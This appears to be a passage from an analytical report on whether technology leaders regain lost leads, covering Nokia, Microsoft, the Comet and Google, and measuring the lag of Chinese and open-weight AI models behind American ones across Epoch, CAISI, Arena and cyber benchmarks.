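Microsoft and Nokia both had a large share of the smartphone market before Apple launched the iPhone in 2007. Nokia sold about half of the world's smartphones that year, and Microsoft's software ran on about 12 percent.

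Nokia lost its lead in smartphones despite having plenty of resources. In 2010 its phone division spent about €3 billion on research and development, while Apple spent $1.8 billion across all its products. Nokia also had about €7 billion in net cash, its own factories and a sales network in almost every country. By 2012 its share of the smartphone market had fallen to about 5 percent.

Nokia's main problem was its software. Its operating system, Symbian, dated from a time when phones had small screens and keypads, and writing apps for it was difficult. As more people bought iPhones and phones running Google's Android, developers wrote more apps for those systems, which attracted more buyers. Arthur described this kind of lock-in.

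Nokia's managers made things worse. In February 2011 the company announced that it would drop Symbian for Microsoft's Windows Phone, but its first Windows phones didn't arrive until November. In the meantime it was selling phones it had publicly declared obsolete. The management scholars Timo Vuori and Quy Huy interviewed 76 people, mostly Nokia managers and engineers, and found that middle managers had been afraid to tell their superiors how far behind the software was. People may remember such fears more clearly after a disaster, but the finding helps explain why so much research money produced so little.

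Microsoft had even more money and did no better in phones. It bought Nokia's phone business in 2014 and wrote off $7.6 billion on it a year later. By 2016 its phone operating system ran on fewer than 1 percent of new smartphones.

Microsoft succeeded in cloud computing, which means renting out computing power and software over the internet. Amazon started renting out servers in 2006, and Microsoft's service, Azure, opened fully in 2010. Microsoft already sold software to most large companies, and many of them wanted to move the same programs and data to the cloud. Under Satya Nadella, who became chief executive in 2014, Microsoft also made Azure work well with Linux, a rival to Windows. In 2018 Microsoft became the world's most valuable company again.

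However, Microsoft's recovery was mostly financial. It never regained a lead in phones or took first place in cloud infrastructure, where it had about 20 percent of the market in 2025 and Amazon had about 30 percent. Nokia also survived by moving to another business, telephone network equipment.

### The Comet and the Boeing 707

The British company de Havilland built the first jet airliner, the Comet, which entered service in May 1952. After two Comets broke up in the air in early 1954, the British government withdrew the plane's certificate of airworthiness. Investigators put a Comet's fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure to simulate flights. The metal failed after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, because small cracks had grown from the corners of openings in the cabin.

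De Havilland kept its engineers and had the support of the government and the national airline. It redesigned the Comet, and in October 1958 the new version, the Comet 4, began the first transatlantic jet passenger service, three weeks before the Boeing 707. But the 707 was faster and could carry about twice as many people. Boeing sold more than 800, while de Havilland built a little over 100 Comets of all versions.

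Boeing had learned to build large jets by making bombers for the US Air Force. It spent about $16 million of its own money on a prototype, which first flew in July 1954. Military orders for a similar tanker aircraft then helped pay for factories and tools. Boeing also benefited from what the British investigators had published about metal fatigue.

The Comet is the closest of these cases to a leader that has to pause for safety. The pause lasted more than four years, and de Havilland came back with an improved version of an old design just as its rivals were finishing new ones. The delay may not have been the only reason de Havilland lost, since the early Comet was small and Boeing might have passed it anyway. The pause also had to be that long because de Havilland had failed to find the weakness before the plane entered service.

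### Do retained resources explain recovery?

| Company or industry | Resources while behind | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intel in processors, 2003–2006 | Very large | Regained the same lead |
| AMD in processors, 2006–2017 | Small | Regained a technical lead, but not a majority of sales |
| Intel in manufacturing, since 2018 | Very large | Competitive again, but not ahead |
| Swiss watchmakers, from the 1970s | Shrinking, but with famous brands and rare skills | Won a different lead, in luxury watches |
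| Microsoft in phones | Very large | Left the market |
| Microsoft in the cloud | Very large | Became a strong second |
| Nokia in phones | Large | Left the market |
| De Havilland in jet airliners | Moderate, with state support | Never regained the lead |

Resources helped these companies survive long enough to try again, but the companies with more resources weren't reliably the ones that recovered. Nokia and Microsoft failed in phones with far more money than AMD had when it recovered. A change of technology didn't reliably lead to recovery either, since the touchscreen smartphone was a new technology and it ruined Nokia's phone business.

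A better explanation might be that resources help when they suit the new technology. Microsoft's corporate customers helped it greatly in cloud computing but hardly at all in phones. But it is much easier to tell afterwards which resources were suitable. In 2007 Nokia's brand, factories and sales network seemed to be what a smartphone maker needed.

The two clearest recoveries of a technical lead, by Intel in 2006 and AMD after 2017, happened in the processor market, where new products appear every year or two and customers can change suppliers without replacing their software. In both cases the rival also made serious mistakes. AI resembles the processor market in that new models appear every few months and most users can switch fairly easily.

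Lost leads were harder to regain in phones and chip manufacturing, because success helped the leader improve. More users brought Apple and Google more apps, and more orders brought TSMC more practice and money. If the leading AI developer's models give it a similar advantage in building the next ones, regaining a lead in AI may be more like Intel's long struggle to catch TSMC than its quick recovery against AMD.

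## Measurements of the gap between AI leaders and followers

Outside groups test almost every important AI model within days of its release, so the gap between leaders and followers is easier to track in AI than it was in watches or jet airliners. Estimates of the gap still vary widely. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model beat the best American models at building web pages, although policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. A week later, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models at cyberattacks.

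### From scores to months

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines dozens of benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. No single benchmark can cover several years of progress, because old models fail nearly all of the hard ones and new models pass nearly all of the easy ones. As *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* explains, the index gets around this by estimating three things together:

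- how capable each model is
- how difficult each benchmark is, meaning how capable a model must be to score 50 percent on it
- how steeply scores on each benchmark rise as models become more capable

A statistical procedure finds the values that best predict all the known scores. Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 points and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

There are two common ways to turn a gap in points into a lag in months. One is to find the American model that was about as good as the follower's and count the months since its release. The other is to divide the gap by the speed at which the frontier is rising. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering.

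Kimi K3 scored 157.3 points, 5.2 fewer than the best American model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5. At 14 points a year, that gap equals a lag of 4.4 months. Comparing Kimi K3 with earlier models that had similar scores gives nearly the same lag. It was slightly better than an OpenAI model from 5.3 months earlier and slightly worse than one from 4.4 months earlier.

The close agreement makes the estimate look more precise than it is. Epoch's 90 percent interval for Kimi K3's score is 154.7 to 159.7 points, so the model's lag could be from about three to eight months even if the American scores were exactly right.

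The two methods give different results for open-weight models. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points and four months. At a rate of 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would take nearly seven months to close.

Most of the difference comes from how Epoch treats ties. To allow for uncertainty, Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results. If an open-weight model beat an older closed model in at least 5 percent of these recalculations, Epoch counted it as having caught up, so a model that was probably worse could still count as equal. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag rose from four months to six. The gap in points is also uncertain, with a 90 percent interval of 7 to 11 points, which would be six to nine months at the usual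 speed.

Epoch also compares the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. So the same gap can reasonably be reported as four, six, seven or eight and a half months. If one article reports four months and a later one reports seven, the follower may not have fallen further behind.

### How China's lag has changed

Epoch AI calculated the lag of Chinese models for every day from 2023 to late 2025 and got an average of seven months, treating models within one point of each other as equal. The longest lag, 14 months, ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed the original GPT-4. Nearly all the leading Chinese models were open-weight, so the seven-month Chinese lag and the four-month open-weight lag cover many of the same developers. The two figures differ partly because Epoch used different periods and rules for ties.

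Epoch's scores from September 2026 show how the best Chinese model compared with the best American one on five dates. The shorter lag is measured from the release of the next better American model, and the longer lag from the release of the best American model that the Chinese model had passed.

| Best Chinese model | Released | Gap (points) | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3.0 | 1.1 to 4.3 |
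| Qwen3 Thinking | July 2025 | 2.7 | 3.3 to 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 6.6 | 7.5 to 8.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 7.6 | 5.0 to 6.4 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 5.2 | 4.4 to 5.3 |

The gap seems to have widened in late 2025 and narrowed again with Kimi K3. But each score could easily be off by two points, so this is weak evidence of a trend in either direction. Between December 2025 and April 2026, the gap in points grew while the lag in time shrank, because American models had been improving faster.

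All of these lags were measured on the day a Chinese model came out, and a lag grows by a month every month until the next Chinese model appears. On September 1, Kimi K3 was still the best Chinese model on the index and Claude Fable 5 the best American one, so the gap remained 5.2 points, but the lag had grown to between 5.9 and 6.8 months. American companies released stronger models that autumn, so these figures may understate the current gap.

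Whether Chinese models seem likely to overtake American ones also depends on the test. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* extends the trends on two indexes. Chinese models would pass American ones in late 2027 on the index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, but would never catch up on Epoch's index. Agent tasks, in which a model carries out several steps with software tools, and short coding problems make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index. The article argues that this index measures everyday usefulness better than general ability. Both forecasts simply extend a few years of data, so neither is very reliable.

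### Public and private tests

When DeepSeek released its V4 Pro model in April 2026, its own test results suggested that the model was about as good as American models from two months earlier. CAISI (2026), the US government's center for testing AI models, put the lag at about eight months.

CAISI chose its nine benchmarks before seeing the results. They covered cyberattacks, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On CAISI's scale, a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so the odds for GPT-5.5 were about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

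Two of the benchmarks were not public, which makes it harder for developers to train their models on the questions. The gap was much wider on one of these, PortBench, than on two public tests:

| Test | Public? | DeepSeek V4 | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | Yes | 97% | 90% | 100% |
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | Yes | 74% | 73% | 81% |
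| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | No | 44% | 41% | 78% |

GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, had nearly the same scores as DeepSeek V4 on both software tests. Unless OpenAI's model also benefited from seeing the public test, a simpler explanation than DeepSeek tuning its model to the public tests is that PortBench is harder and separates strong models better. However, Epoch thinks that open-weight developers probably tune their models to public benchmarks more than closed developers do, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private ones.

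CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 lags by eight months agrees with Epoch's scores, which put the model within a point of GPT-5, released eight and a half months earlier. CAISI called DeepSeek V4 the most capable Chinese model it had tested, but on Epoch's index Kimi K2.6 was already ahead of it and trailed the American frontier by only five or six months. The eight-month estimate therefore seems about right for DeepSeek but probably overstates China's overall lag.

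The next evaluation, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), found a shorter lag. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June, was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier. Z.ai had claimed that its model was between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, which would be a lag of two months at most. But on PortBench, CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

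The GLM-5.2 evaluation also shows that a benchmark can hide a gap between models when they all score near the maximum. CAISI compared five models, including Claude Mythos Preview, on three mathematics benchmarks, and every score was between 95 and 100 percent, so GLM-5.2 looked as good as the American frontier. On PortBench, however, it scored 42 percent, while Mythos Preview scored 80.

### What Arena ratings mean

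Arena is a website where people compare the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into ratings similar to the Elo ratings of chess players. Stanford University's *AI Index 2026* reported that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 Arena points, and described this as a lead of 2.7 percent.

Leaving ties aside, a model rated d points higher than another should win a share of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the votes. The American model's 39-point lead therefore implies that voters preferred its answer in about 56 percent of comparisons.

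The 2.7 percent figure means very little. It is the 39-point lead divided by a rating of about 1,450, but the scale's zero point is arbitrary because only differences between ratings affect the expected result. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the American model would still win 56 percent of the votes, but its lead would fall to 1.6 percent.

A model with a small lead on Arena may have a large lead on difficult work. Most voters can judge whether an answer is clear and useful, but fewer can tell whether a long proof or a large program is correct. As models improve, voters may also find it harder to tell two good answers apart.

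Ratings on Arena have become much more crowded near the top. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, studied 422 models from 59 organizations. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the rating gap between the first and 10th models shrank by 53 percent, the gap between the first and 20th by 61 percent, and the gap between the first and 50th by 66 percent. One developer can hold several of these places, but the number of developers within 100 points of the leader also grew by a factor of 2.4.

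They also tested whether developers improve most where they are furthest behind. They looked at 12 developers that had replaced their best model at least four times, across eight categories such as coding, mathematics and creative writing. After they allowed for differences between developers, categories and quarters, a gap 10 points larger was associated with 4.8 points more improvement in the next model, a catch-up coefficient of 0.48.

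The coefficient describes only the additional progress that goes with an additional gap. It doesn't mean that each new model closes half of the gap to the leader, which keeps improving too. The coefficient could also partly reflect luck, because a model whose rating happens to be too low looks further behind than it is, and its successor then seems to improve more. Raman and colleagues corrected for this. They also split 116,257 Arena comparisons at random into two halves and found that luck alone would produce a coefficient of only about 0.10.

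Raman and colleagues caution that their results don't establish that competition on leaderboards causes models to converge, because competition and model development influence each other. The results fit Gan's assumption that a follower advances faster when it is further behind, but they don't show that diffusion is the reason, because they can't separate copying from a developer's own research. Many of the developers are American, so the crowding is better evidence of competition in general than of the gap between the United States and China.

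### One model, several lags

The results for Kimi K3 range from a narrow lead to a large deficit:

| Test | What it measures | Result for Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, front-end coding | Web pages that people like | Ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Artificial Analysis index | Mostly agent tasks and short coding problems | 1.2 to 1.6 months behind |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Dozens of benchmarks | 4.4 to 5.3 months behind |
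| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | Behind a model from seven months earlier |
| "The Last Ones" | A 32-step cyberattack | 17 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models |

Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose, none of which tested cyberattacks or research-level mathematics. The results are good evidence that Moonshot had nearly caught up in the skills it tested, but little evidence about other skills.

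The cyberattack result comes from *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by CAISI and its British government counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of 10 attempts, compared with six or seven for the most reliable American models.

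Long tasks can turn a small difference in reliability into a large difference in results. Suppose the 32 steps are equally hard, and a model fails if it gets any of them wrong. A model that gets each step right 98.9 percent of the time would then finish 70 percent of its attempts, while one that gets each step right 93.1 percent of the time would finish only 10 percent. On a benchmark of short questions, the two models would score less than six points apart.

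Tests of other open-weight models also suggest that followers are further behind on long tasks. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short cyber tasks and almost seven months behind on simulated attacks like "The Last Ones". UK AISI considers the longer figure weaker evidence because it had only a few such simulations. Overall, it found that the cyber lag of open-weight models had narrowed from between six and 10 months in 2025 to between four and seven. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a similar range of four to eight months, using other groups' data that covers more than cyberattacks.

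### Cost

Most of these comparisons ignore the cost of running a model. For cyber tasks that both models always solved, UK AISI put the cost per task at $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2, which was about as capable. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, so actual costs may differ. When a follower matches an old American model at less than half the price, comparing capability alone understates the follower's progress.

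However, American companies also release cheaper models that match their own older ones, so CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, a low-cost American model of similar ability. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 percent below GPT-5.4 mini's to 41 percent above. Some of the apparent cost advantage of Chinese models comes from comparing them with expensive American models that cheaper American ones can now replace.

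Prices also don't show how many copies of a model a country can run at once. If two countries had equally good models but one had far more chips, that country could get much more work from its model.

### Unreleased models and the time to catch up

Public scores leave out models that developers keep to themselves. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* reports that Anthropic's staff could use a version of Claude Mythos Preview starting on February 24, 2026, and estimates that version's score on Epoch's index at about 161. No public model reached that level until April 23. When a Chinese model reaches 161, a measurement based on public releases will understate its lag by about two months, unless Chinese developers also hold models back.

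For a follower further behind, counting one secret model may hardly change the lag in months. If we count Mythos Preview from February 24, Kimi K3's shorter lag rises only from 4.4 to 4.7 months, because OpenAI released a model better than Kimi K3 nine days later. Counting Mythos Preview would have changed the gap in points much more. When Kimi K2.6 came out in April, it was 7.6 points behind the best public model and about 10 behind Mythos Preview.

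None of these measurements gives the catch-up time. The closest thing to an estimate in the same article is a forecast, based on the trend in Chinese scores, that China would match Mythos Preview around March 2027. That would be 11 months after Anthropic announced the model, about twice Kimi K3's lag. The article used a preliminary score for Kimi K3 that was nearly two points lower than Epoch's later score, so the forecast date may be a month or two too late.

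Even a perfect forecast of this kind would not give the catch-up time, because the trend comes from years when American companies kept releasing new models that Chinese developers could learn from.

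## Google's recovery after ChatGPT and other changes of rank

Google has made the clearest comeback of any AI company. It invented much of the technology behind ChatGPT, fell well behind OpenAI in 2023, and had the best released model by late 2025.

### How Google fell behind and came back

In June 2017, eight researchers at Google published the transformer, the neural network design that later chatbots relied on. Google presented a chatbot called LaMDA in 2021 and a language model called PaLM, which beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on most standard tests, in 2022. It did not offer either to the public at the time, partly because executives feared that a chatbot that made things up would damage Google's reputation.

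OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so Google had probably lost its technical lead before most outsiders noticed. Within weeks of ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, Google's management declared a "code red" and moved teams onto AI products.

Google's rushed response went badly at first. The company announced its chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 with an advertisement in which Bard got a fact about a space telescope wrong. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Bard opened to users in March, a week after GPT-4 came out, and ran on a much weaker model.

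In April 2023 Google merged its two main AI groups, Google Brain and the London laboratory DeepMind, into Google DeepMind. The first Gemini models followed in December. Scores from Epoch AI show how far each of these Google models was from the best model of any other company on the day it came out:

| Release | Google model | Points from the best rival |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | PaLM 2-L | 11.5 behind |
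| December 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Pro | 9.3 behind |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.6 behind |
| January 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 6.5 behind |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.0 ahead |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 2.8 ahead |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6 behind |
| August 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 5.4 behind |

Google had nearly caught up by May 2024, but OpenAI released the first reasoning models that September, and Google had to catch up again. Google took the lead with Gemini 2.5 Pro, two years after GPT-4 was released. However, OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024 and was about to release it, so Google's first lead may have existed only among released models.

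Gemini 3 Pro worried OpenAI more. About two weeks after its release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a code red of his own and postponed other projects to improve ChatGPT. GPT-5.2 came out on December 11.

Google then fell behind a second time. In May 2026 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised a major new model for June, but it never came out, according to *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026). Axios had blamed the delay partly on poor morale at Google DeepMind. Kimi K3, released in July by the Chinese start-up Moonshot, scored 2.7 points above Google's best model, although Google was one of the richest companies in the world, with some of the largest data centers, and China was short of chips. Gemini 3.7 Flash almost closed that gap in August.

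Google recovered with its Gemini 4 models. It released the first, Argon, to a small group of security specialists on September 30. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave it 53 points, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 23 more than Google's previous large model. Bloomberg reported that some Google employees were less impressed with it in internal tests, which Google denied. Four weeks later, another version, Carbon, took first place on a revised index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). It led on four of the nine tests, though not in coding. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took first place from it in November.

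At the end of 2026, Google is close to the frontier again but does not clearly lead, and its exact position is hard to judge. *Google's Gemini 4 Neon Takes the LiveBench Crown From OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gemini 4 Neon was 2.5 points ahead of both rivals on LiveBench. But the article dates the benchmark data to 12 days before the model's launch, so the result is doubtful. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on valuable professional work such as chip design and finance, ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first. It called Gemini 4 Neon an impressive improvement but "still overrated."

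### What explains the recovery?

Google has designed its own AI chips, called TPUs, since the mid-2010s, and trains Gemini on them. This makes it less dependent on Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, and means it doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin. Rivals evidently think the chips are good, since Anthropic uses many of them and *This Week*, a technology news roundup, reports that Meta signed a multibillion-dollar deal to rent them. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that shipments of TPU computing power doubled in a single quarter of 2026. But Google also had TPUs when it was behind in 2023 and in the summer of 2026, and Anthropic passed it partly by using them. The chips therefore help explain why Google could recover, but not when it did.

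Money may also have helped Google recover, but it can't be the whole explanation. Alphabet made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, so it could pay for two years of second-rate models without asking investors for more money. A start-up in that position might have closed. But Microsoft, Amazon and Meta were also very rich, and none of them has ever led on Epoch's index.

There is better evidence that research staff mattered. DeepMind had spent years on reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, which developers also use to teach models to reason. This probably helped Google release an experimental reasoning model only three months after OpenAI's first. In August 2024 Google also reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal with the start-up Character.AI that brought back Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, to help lead work on Gemini. Still, employing the transformer's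 inventors had not kept Google ahead in 2022.

The merger fits the timing of Google's recovery fairly well. Before April 2023, Google's two groups built separate models and competed for chips. A year later, the gap had shrunk from more than 11 points to less than two. But Google was spending much more on AI by then, and the shock of ChatGPT would have changed its priorities anyway. The merged group was also responsible for the missed release in 2026.

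Data is a weaker explanation for Google's recovery. Google owns YouTube and has scanned millions of books, which may have helped Gemini, especially with video, but nobody outside Google has measured by how much. OpenAI reportedly transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos for training, so Google wasn't the only company using this material.

Distribution through Google's search engine, its Chrome browser and Android phones brought Gemini users more than it improved test scores.

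These advantages made a comeback likely, but they didn't prevent Google from falling behind a second time. In 2026 it had more chips, money and users than in 2023, and it had already merged its AI groups. It still went more than seven months without releasing a model above its smaller Flash class.

### Who has led since GPT-4

Google's two leads were short, as were most others. The table shows which company had the highest-scoring released model on Epoch's index, from GPT-4 until November 17, 2026:

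| Took the lead | Company | Model | Margin (points) | Days in front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 14, 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | – | 352 |
| February 29, 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 0.3 | 40 |
| April 9, 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | 1.1 | 72 |
| June 20, 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.2 | 84 |
| September 12, 2024 | OpenAI | o1-mini | 6.6 | 200 |
| March 31, 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.0 | 16 |
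| April 16, 2025 | OpenAI | o3 | 2.4 | 216 |
| November 18, 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 2.8 | 23 |
| December 11, 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 2.0 | 180 |
| June 9, 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 0.8 | 86 |
| September 3, 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | About 2 | 67 |
| November 9, 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | About 5 | 8, then a near-tie |

The rows up to Claude Fable 5 use Epoch's scores from September 2026. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164. Epoch later put GPT-6 Astra at 169, and Bogaart and colleagues report 174 for Fable 5.2. By November 17, GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched Fable 5.2. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) describes these two models as the top of the index.

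OpenAI led for 81 percent of the 1,344 days, Anthropic for 16 percent and Google for 3 percent. OpenAI lost the lead six times. It regained the lead after between 16 and 86 days the first five times, and drew roughly level about a week after the sixth loss.

In nine of the 11 changes, the new leader had led before. Among the consumer brands that Golder, Irwin and Mitra studied, this happened in about 11 percent of changes. The AI rate is higher partly because only three companies have ever led on the index. That small number also makes the AI record more relevant than the brand statistics to a race between two countries.

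The median completed lead lasted 84 days. The two most recent completed leads lasted 86 and 67 days, so leads have not been getting longer. If AI were already helping the leader pull away, leads would probably be getting longer, although a few months of data can't rule out a change that has only just begun.

The exact dates are less reliable than the general pattern. The new leader was ahead by more than three points in only two of the 11 changes, and by about two points or less in seven. Epoch AI also revises its scores as new test results arrive. GPT-5.2 is now slightly above Gemini 3 Pro, but was two points below it in an earlier set of scores. On those earlier scores, Google's second lead would have lasted into 2026 instead of ending after 23 days.

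The leader can also depend on the subject. When GPT-6 Astra took first place overall, Lee found that it set a record in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 points to 167. Artificial Analysis (2026) rated the two models equal on its general index, but Astra cost about 40 percent as much per task as Fable.

Including unreleased models would also change the record. Counting Claude Mythos Preview from its first use inside Anthropic would give the company another 58 days in the lead. But OpenAI and Google may have had unreleased models that were just as good.

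### Anthropic's long wait

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic lost the lead on Epoch's index in September 2024, when OpenAI's first reasoning models overtook Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and did not regain it for 635 days. ProPakistani reported its return to first place in June 2026, when the published scores were 161 for Claude Fable 5 and 160 for OpenAI's best model.

This is the longest absence from which any developer on the index has come back. Anthropic lacked Google's advertising profits, but it had billions of dollars from investors, including Amazon and Google, and a strong business in programming tools. Customers who wanted help with code could reasonably prefer Claude even when another model had a higher overall score, and their payments helped fund Anthropic's next model.

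Anthropic's return also counts against its 2023 prediction to investors that nobody could catch the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026, since Anthropic did not lead the index on any day in 2025. This is only an early test, because the prediction was mainly about the years after 2026.

### Developers that came close and fell back

Several other developers have come within three points of the frontier without ever leading:

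| Developer | Closest approach | Gap then (points) | Gap on September 1, 2026 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | July 2025 | 0.6 | 6.3 |
| Meta | July 2024 | 1.0 | 7.3 |
| Mistral | July 2024 | 2.5 | 20.0 |
| DeepSeek | January 2025 | 3.0 | 7.3 |

Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, the month GPT-4 came out. In 2024 the company set up a data center with 100,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis in about four months. A year later, its Grok 4 model was almost level with the best released model, so a newcomer with enough money and chips could go from nothing to the frontier in 28 months. xAI has since had more difficulty staying there.

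Meta had the best open-weight model in July 2024. Its next generation of models, Llama 4, was 11.6 points behind the frontier in April 2025. Meta then spent $14.3 billion on a 49 percent stake in the data company Scale AI, hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new laboratory, and offered star researchers very large pay packages.

Epoch's list has no new Meta model for a year after Llama 4. By early April 2026, Meta's best model on the index was no better than OpenAI's models from almost 19 months earlier. Releasing Muse Spark then cut Meta's lag to under five months. So a long lag doesn't prove that a developer can't catch up, because it may have stopped releasing models while it rebuilt. But Meta has not fully caught up. The frontier kept advancing, and Meta's next two models on the index were seven to eight points behind it.

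In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that its R1 model performed similarly to OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. Investors panicked, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. On Epoch's broader index, however, R1 scored slightly below o1. DeepSeek's next major model, V4 Pro, was 12.5 points behind when it came out in April 2026, though an August update reduced the gap to about seven. By then, Moonshot had passed DeepSeek inside China, so DeepSeek's decline did not mean that China as a whole had fallen back.

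The French company Mistral has fallen furthest. Its best model on the index in 2026 scored slightly below o1, a model more than 16 months older. Mistral had far less money for chips than its American rivals, and it has concentrated on European businesses and governments that want a local supplier.

Other companies gave up on the frontier. Inflection, an American start-up that had raised more than $1 billion, lost its founders and most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024. The Chinese start-up 01.AI stopped training the largest models about a year later. An account of AI comebacks that omits such companies has the same survivor bias as the old statistics on pioneers.

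Developers that have led the index have a very good record of regaining the lead, but those that only came close have not recovered as well. Money alone doesn't explain the difference, since Meta, which only came close, is far richer than Anthropic, which has led.

### Users and revenue

Google's technical recovery did not give it the lead in users. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025, and in September 2026 OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in all. A month later, Alphabet said the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier. A monthly count includes people who open an app only once a month, so Gemini trails by more than the difference between the two figures.

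Both grew by roughly half in about a year, even though Google took and then lost the technical lead during that time. Most people don't switch chatbots because of a few points on an index. Being first with a popular product has given OpenAI a more durable lead in users than in technology, but Gemini's growth shows how much distribution can help a latecomer.

By the estimates Tech Brew gave, Anthropic earns more than OpenAI, although far fewer people use Claude, because Anthropic sells mainly to businesses. The press was already describing OpenAI as playing catch-up in May 2026, a month before Anthropic took the lead on Epoch's index. Investors did not treat Anthropic's 635 days behind as a permanent defeat. When the company went public in November, the share sale raised $81 billion and valued it at about $1.5 trillion. The shares closed their first day 17 percent above the offer price, according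 to *Anthropic's Nasdaq debut opens its books to public scrutiny* (Linford, 2026).

### From a company to a country

Every company in the table that took the lead is American. Epoch AI found that every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was also American, and this remained true in 2026. The lead has therefore passed between companies 11 times but never between countries, so this record can't be used to estimate how often countries regain a lost lead.

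Google's case is still a fairly good parallel for a United States that slowed down and fell behind China. Google held its chatbots back partly out of caution, kept its researchers at work, and had the chips and money to recover once it decided to hurry. The United States would also start with far more chips than China.

Google's recovery is a poor parallel for China. A rich company can buy its way back only if suppliers are allowed to sell it what it needs, and Google never faced a ban on shipments of advanced chips. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem."

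An American recovery would also lack some of the advantages Google had. Google could test OpenAI's products from the day they came out and hire people from other American laboratories, but China could keep its best models private and stop its engineers from leaving. OpenAI also could not stop Google from building data centers, while a government with a strong enough lead in cyberattacks might try to stop a rival country from building them.

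On the other hand, a country can regain the lead through any of its companies. Suppose that the United States had three strong developers, each with a 50 percent chance of regaining the lead within two years. If their chances were independent, there would be an 87.5 percent chance that at least one would succeed. A law that slowed all three equally would make them more likely to fail together, so the figure would be lower while the law was in force. If the country repealed it, each developer could try again in its own way.

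A delay may matter more to a country than to a company. Google first led the index two years after the release of GPT-4, and the harm from the delay was mainly lost users and some embarrassment. A country that fell two years behind in a technology that can break into power grids and military networks could suffer much more, even if it recovered as completely as Google did.

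## Distillation, open models and other ways capabilities spread

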